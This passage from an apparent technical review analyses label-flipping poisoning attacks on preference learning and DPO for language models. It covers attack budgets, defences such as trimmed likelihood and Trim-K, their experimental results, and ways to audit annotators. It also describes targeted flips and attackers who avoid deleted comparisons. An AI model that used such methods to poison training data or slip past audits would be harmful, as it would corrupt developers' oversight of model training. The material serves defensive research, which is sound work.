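The most important difference is how much honest data counteracts the attack. Little honest data counteracts a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger, because ordinary text contains almost no evidence of what should follow the trigger. Adding more ordinary text therefore does little to dilute the attack. The same could be true of preference attacks that use a rare trigger. Souly and colleagues found this pattern when they poisoned data for fine-tuning, which is closer to preference learning. The pattern also agrees with the theory for additions, in which honest comparisons on unrelated subjects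 don't increase the number of comparisons the attacker must add.

An attack without a trigger often has to outweigh honest answers to the same kind of question. When Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make a model harmful in general, they had to flip about 25% of the comparisons (roughly 10,600), even when they chose which ones to flip carefully. Nearly every honest label in a harmlessness dataset works against this goal, so a larger dataset of the same kind should require more flips.

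## Attack budgets as assumptions in defences

An attacker who can alter every answer can make the comparisons agree with any reward, and no learning method can then recover the true one. Every provable defence therefore assumes an attack budget, and its guarantee covers only attackers who stay within that budget. Researchers have stated the budget in four ways. For online attacks, Yang and colleagues limit the attacker to C altered answers per trajectory. For fixed datasets, Yang and colleagues allow K label flips, while Mandal and colleagues allow changes to a share ε of the comparisons. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) limits the global attack cost to G.

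| Budget | What the theorem bounds | How the bound grows |
|---|---|---|
| C alterations per trajectory | Queries needed to learn a nearly optimal policy | In proportion to C, above a threshold |
| K flips in a dataset of N | Distance from the policy that honest labels would produce | With K/N and with the effect of each flip |
| Share ε of a dataset | Expected reward lost compared with the best policy | Between roughly ε and ε^(1/4), depending on the data |
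| G flips in total | Reward lost over all rounds | In proportion to G |

An attack can fall within one budget and outside another, as with the local and global costs described earlier. A limit on the total number or share of falsified answers lets the attacker falsify every answer about a few trajectories, but a low limit per trajectory doesn't.

### A total over all rounds

In the problem that Di and colleagues study, the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, chooses two responses and receives one comparison between them. Its regret is how far each response falls short of the best one available, summed over both responses and all T rounds. The attacker sees the pair and the honest comparison before deciding whether to flip it.

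The defence fits the reward by weighted maximum likelihood. A comparison counts for less when the learner is uncertain about it, because a false answer there would move the estimate furthest. If the developer knows G, the regret is at most

Õ( d√T/κ + dG/κ ),

where d is the number of features, κ is the smallest slope of σ, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Averaged over the rounds, the bound is proportional to 1/√T + G/T. With a million rounds, 1,000 flips therefore add as much to it as honest learning does, and 10,000 flips (1% of the answers) add ten times as much.

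The attacks on bandits described earlier, which need a budget of only O(log T) against an ordinary learner, would fail against this one. Under that budget, its regret stays at about √T, so the share of rounds in which its choices are worse by a fixed amount must shrink toward zero as T grows. To force a bad target on it, an attacker would have to flip a number of answers nearly proportional to T, or exceed the budget that the developer assumed.

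Di and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no method can remove the attack term, which can be large. For the logistic σ, their refined method removes 1/κ from the honest term, but the attack term is still proportional to B/κ, where B is the maximum permitted length of the reward weights. Raising B from 1 to 3 multiplies B/κ by about 130, because the logistic curve is so flat at large reward differences.

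### A share of the dataset

Mandal and colleagues assume an attacker who inspects the finished dataset and rewrites up to a share ε of it, including the trajectory features. Their defence replaces ordinary maximum likelihood with a trimmed version, which fits the reward to the 1 − ε share of comparisons that gives the highest likelihood. Solving this exactly is hard, so the algorithm alternates between fitting the reward and dropping the comparisons that are least likely under the current fit. It stops when a round improves the likelihood by less than ε². The learner then passes the reward to an existing offline reinforcement learning method that tolerates corrupted data.

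The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the feature space. The weaker conditions compare the dataset with the trajectories a good policy would produce, instead of requiring variation in every direction.

| Condition on the data | Growth with ε | At ε = 1% | At ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage of all features | ε · e^√ln(1/ε) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
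| Low relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |

With the weakest guarantee, halving the loss requires reducing the corrupted share to a sixteenth of its value. The entries also omit factors for the length of the task and the number of features, which can be very large. The √ε bound contains d^(3/2), which is about 21,000 for 768 features. If every other factor were one, the bound for a one-step task would fall below one only when ε was under about two in a billion. The result shows how the loss shrinks as corruption disappears, but it doesn't provide a useful guarantee for a language model trained on data with 1% of the labels flipped.

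Trimming can also mistake honest disagreement for corruption. For example, 1,000 honest comparisons, with 700 for A and 300 for B, imply a reward difference of 0.85. If the developer sets ε to 10%, the method drops 100 of the answers for B, because those are the least likely, and estimates the difference as ln(700/200), or 1.25. Even when there is an attack, trimming can increase the error, because the budget specifies how many answers are false but not which way they were flipped. If an attacker had flipped 100 answers from A to B, trimming would move the estimate from 0.41 to 0.69, closer to 0.85. If the attacker had flipped 100 answers from B to A, trimming would move it from 1.39 to 2.08, further from 0.85.

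### More queries for each trajectory

For online learning, Yang and colleagues propose Robust Preference-to-Reward, which changes one step of the interface they attack. After m queries about a trajectory, let ō be the share of answers that favour it. The robust interface raises this share to

o′ = ō + γ(1 − ō), with γ = C/(C + m),

and then converts o′ into a reward difference. The reasoning is that an attacker may have lowered ō, and that a higher estimate encourages the learner to explore the trajectory.

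The theorem guarantees, with high probability, a policy within the chosen margin of the best one under the true rewards, provided that

m = max{ 256 · d · ln(4d/δ) / (ε₀²α²), 32 · C · √d / (αε₀) }.

As before, d is the Eluder dimension, δ sets the permitted probability of failure, ε₀ is the tolerance for rewards and α is the smallest slope of σ. The first expression doesn't depend on the attacker. Once C is large enough that the second expression exceeds the first, doubling C doubles the number of queries but doesn't change the quality of the learned policy.

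Rearranging the second expression gives the share of answers that the attacker may alter:

C/m ≤ αε₀ / (32√d).

With the values from the grid experiment, the theorem lets the attacker flip about 5 million of the 8 trillion answers about each trajectory, or about 6 in 10 million. The limit is higher for easier problems but still small. It is about 1 in 5,000 with d = 10 and ε₀ = 0.1, and less than 1% even with d = 1 and a tolerance as wide as the whole range of rewards.

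The attack that succeeded against the undefended interface far exceeds this budget. For a step to the right, it had to change at least 20% of the answers, more than 300,000 times the tolerated share. An attacker who only wanted "right" to look worse than "down" would still have to change about 15%. Neither the attack theorem nor the defence theorem applies between 6 in 10 million and 15%, and any realistic attacker would fall in that range.

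In the test of the defence, the simulated attacker used the whole budget against every trajectory that didn't go down. Under this attack, the robust interface chose the best action in 24,429,701 of 25 million decisions (97.72%), compared with 24,429,805 (also 97.72%) for the original interface without an attack.

Yang and colleagues didn't test the original interface against the same attacker. It would very probably have given the same result, because flipping 6 in 10 million answers lowers the estimated reward of "right" by about 0.000003, far less than its 0.1 lead over the next-best action. The experiment shows that the defence does no visible harm at this budget, but not that it protects the learner.

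In the proof, tampering can shift the average answer by up to C/m, and the upward correction counts as a further error of up to C/m, since γ is always smaller than that. Asking more questions makes both errors small enough. Without the correction, the same argument works with 16 in place of 32 in the second expression, so the plain interface has the same guarantee with half as many attack-related queries.

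A small example shows why a correction in a fixed direction can't improve the worst case. Suppose 65 of 100 honest answers favour a trajectory, and C is 10:

| What the attacker does | Share without the correction | Share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 68.2% |
| Flips ten answers against the trajectory | 55% | 59.1% |
| Flips ten answers in its favour | 75% | 77.3% |

The correction recovers about four of the ten points when the attacker lowers the share, but increases the largest possible error from 10 points to 12.3. It can't restore the order of two queried trajectories once an attack has reversed it, because it preserves the order of their averages. It can only lift a trajectory past the reference, whose reward the interface does not query.

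As with the undefended interface, extra queries help only against an attacker whose C stays fixed as m grows.

### Deleting the comparisons that could do most harm

For a fixed dataset, Yang and colleagues don't try to find the flipped labels. They score each comparison by the size of the constant gradient shift that a flip would cause in log-linear DPO. This size is the same whichever way the label points, so the defender can calculate it even on attacked data. Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but multiplies each one's loss by

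e^(−(K + 1 − rank)/τ),

where the comparison with the highest score has rank 1. A τ near zero is almost the same as deletion, and a very large τ almost the same as ordinary DPO.

Both methods change what the learner would learn from honest labels, so the analysis splits the error in the gradient into two parts. The clean bias is the change that deletion or downweighting would cause if nobody had flipped anything. The surviving attack effect comes from flips that remain in the training data. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the ordered scores and S the sum of the K largest. After Trim-K, no remaining comparison scores above s_(K+1), which gives

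clean bias ≤ (K · s_(K+1) + S) / N,
surviving attack effect ≤ K · s_(K+1) / (N − K).

Ordinary DPO, which has no defence, has no clean bias, and K flips can shift its average gradient by at most S/N. The bound for Trim-K includes S/N as one of its terms, so the closed-form guarantee can never be better than the worst case for ordinary DPO. The same is true of the formula for Soft-Trim-K. For example, if 100 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 2, the rest have a score of 0.5, and K is 100, the undefended worst case is 0.2 and the closed-form bound with trimming is about 0.31.

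A sharper version of the theorem uses the actual clean bias, which can be much smaller than the closed-form value because the closed form assumes that the deleted gradients all point the same way. If the deleted comparisons have the same average gradient as the dataset, the clean bias is zero and the total bound is 0.056 instead of 0.2. In this example, trimming improves the guarantee whenever the clean bias is below about 0.14. However, calculating the bias requires the honest labels, which the defender doesn't have. Trimming also can't improve the bound if all scores are equal, since the attacker's K flips then make up a larger share of a smaller dataset.

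To limit how far an attack can change the policy, the theorem divides the gradient error by μ, the curvature of the loss within a bounded region where training must stay. The result limits the distance between the parameters trained with and without the attack, however long training continues. Half the square of that limit bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies. In the main experiment, with 384 features and β = 1, μ can be at most about 0.0026, so a gradient error of only 0.01 permits a divergence of about 7. The researchers measured divergences below 0.35 for all their defences, so the experiments are much more informative than the guarantee.

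### Three attacks on the same dataset

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues used 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and an attacker who flipped 48,000 of them, or 30%. They call this a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They gave the defender the correct K and measured the divergence from a DPO policy trained on honest labels, using 100 candidate responses per prompt. Some versions also penalise moving the parameters away from the reference policy.

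| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-score flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO, designed for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
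| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best where the attacker flipped the comparisons with the highest scores, which are the ones Trim-K deletes. The remaining 0.018 is the clean bias. The targeted attack, a harder test, uses the pursuit search described earlier to steer the policy towards the opposite of what honest training would teach. Trim-K deleted only 42% of this attack's flips, so flips still made up about 25% of the remaining data. Trim-K alone then did worse than no defence.

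Trim-K with the penalty improves on ordinary DPO against the targeted attack, and the penalty accounts for about 93% of that improvement. Trimming accounts for the rest. The scores do help, since the divergence was 0.009 higher when the researchers deleted the same number of comparisons at random. WDPO, which does no trimming, did better than Trim-K with the penalty. But when nobody attacks, both WDPO and the penalty move the policy further from the honest one than 48,000 random flips do.

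rDPO's performance depends heavily on the kind of budget. The method assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, and the researchers gave it the correct error rate of 30%. It was the best method in the table against random flips and the worst against targeted ones.

At smaller budgets, the cost of defending can exceed the damage from the attack. In a further test with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, a targeted attack flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels:

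| Dataset | 5%: DPO | 5%: Trim-K with penalty | 30%: DPO | 30%: Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.030 |

Most of the successful attacks on language models described earlier altered 5% of the data or less, and the experiments here don't show that trimming would stop them. The experiments average the divergence over ordinary prompts, so an attack confined to one topic or trigger would barely change the average. They also don't include an attacker who knows K and avoids the comparisons the defender will delete, although the theorem covers this case.

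The theorem doesn't extend to neural networks, where the effect of flipping a label changes during training. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a very small network on fixed text features, with 30% of the labels flipped. The divergence was 0.213 with ordinary DPO, 0.297 with Trim-K, 0.141 with the penalty and 0.115 with both. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106.

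### Setting a budget from access

A developer can't infer the attack budget from the data, but may be able to derive it from who can change which comparisons. If 200 annotators each label 800 comparisons and the developer wants protection against any two of them, K is 1,600, or 1% of the dataset. If workloads differ, K should be the sum of the two largest workloads. This assumes that each annotator is a separate person. If one attacker can open many accounts, the developer has to count the accounts that attacker could afford instead of the number of suspected people. If an attacker controls the labelling software or the finished file, K equals N and none of these guarantees applies.

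When the budget applies per trajectory, the developer can limit corruption by controlling which annotators receive each query. If every answer about a trajectory comes from a different annotator, c dishonest annotators can alter at most c of them. Random assignment may allow a budget below c, but it must still be higher than the average number of dishonest answers per trajectory. For example, if 10 of 1,000 annotators are dishonest and each trajectory goes to 100 annotators chosen at random, the average is one dishonest answer per trajectory. But across 1,000 trajectories, the developer has to set the budget C at about seven to make it very unlikely that any trajectory exceeds it.

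Repeated labelling reduces the attacker's share only if it brings in more honest people. If 1% of annotators are dishonest, they still give 1% of the answers when everyone is asked ten times as many questions. Meeting the tolerance in the grid experiment would require a pool of about 1.6 million people for each dishonest one.

Developers can also audit a dataset by collecting new labels, but this is a weak way to estimate a small attack budget. Suppose honest people choose the better response 65% of the time. Two honest answers to the same query then differ 45.5% of the time, and flipping 1% of the labels raises their disagreement with new honest answers only to about 45.6%. Even if the developer knew the honest disagreement rate exactly, they would need more than a million repeated labels to detect that difference with reasonable confidence. If honest people chose the better response 95%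 of the time, about 5,000 would be enough.

Checking individual annotators is more practical, since the false labels aren't diluted by everyone else's. An annotator who reverses every label disagrees with a trusted colleague about 90% of the time instead of about 10%, which is obvious after a few checks. An annotator who reverses only a few chosen labels can still escape notice, so the developer has to base K on how many labels that person could have flipped, not on how many flips the audit found.

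### Guessing too low or too high

If the budget is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, though the method doesn't necessarily fail at once. Yang and colleagues fixed a targeted attack at 20% of the labels and varied the share that the defender assumed:

| Dataset and assumed share | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences, 0% | 0.074 | 0.039 |
| Stanford Human Preferences, 8% | 0.081 | 0.038 |
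| Stanford Human Preferences, 32% | 0.089 | 0.036 |
| HH-RLHF, 0% | 0.082 | 0.064 |
| HH-RLHF, 8% | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| HH-RLHF, 32% | 0.110 | 0.063 |

With the penalty, the defence beat ordinary DPO at every assumed share, including zero, and a larger K made only a slight difference. Without the penalty, deleting more comparisons increased the divergence, both below and above the true share. Underestimating the share therefore did little harm in this test, because trimming contributed little even at the correct K.

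Overestimating the attack budget does harm even when there is no attack. When Yang and colleagues set K to 48,000 on honest data, Trim-K moved the policy by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007. Soft-Trim-K keeps 9% of the weight of the top-scoring comparison and nearly all the weight of those near the cutoff. The highest scores belong to pairs of responses that differ most, and deleting those pairs from honest data did more harm than deleting the same number at random. Trimmed likelihood instead discards the answers that disagree with the majority, so a group with unusual but sincere preferences would lose its influence first. In the robust interface, setting C too high leads to more queries and a larger upward correction.

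Tuning the budget for performance doesn't reveal how many labels an attacker flipped. In the test with 20% of labels flipped, the researchers also chose K by how closely the resulting policy matched one trained on honest labels, using held-out comparisons. For Trim-K without the penalty, this selected K = 0 in eight of nine runs. Across all methods, only 15 of 36 selected values were at least as large as the true number of flips, so the other 21 policies had no guarantee. A real defender couldn't select K this way, because they wouldn't have the policy trained on honest labels.
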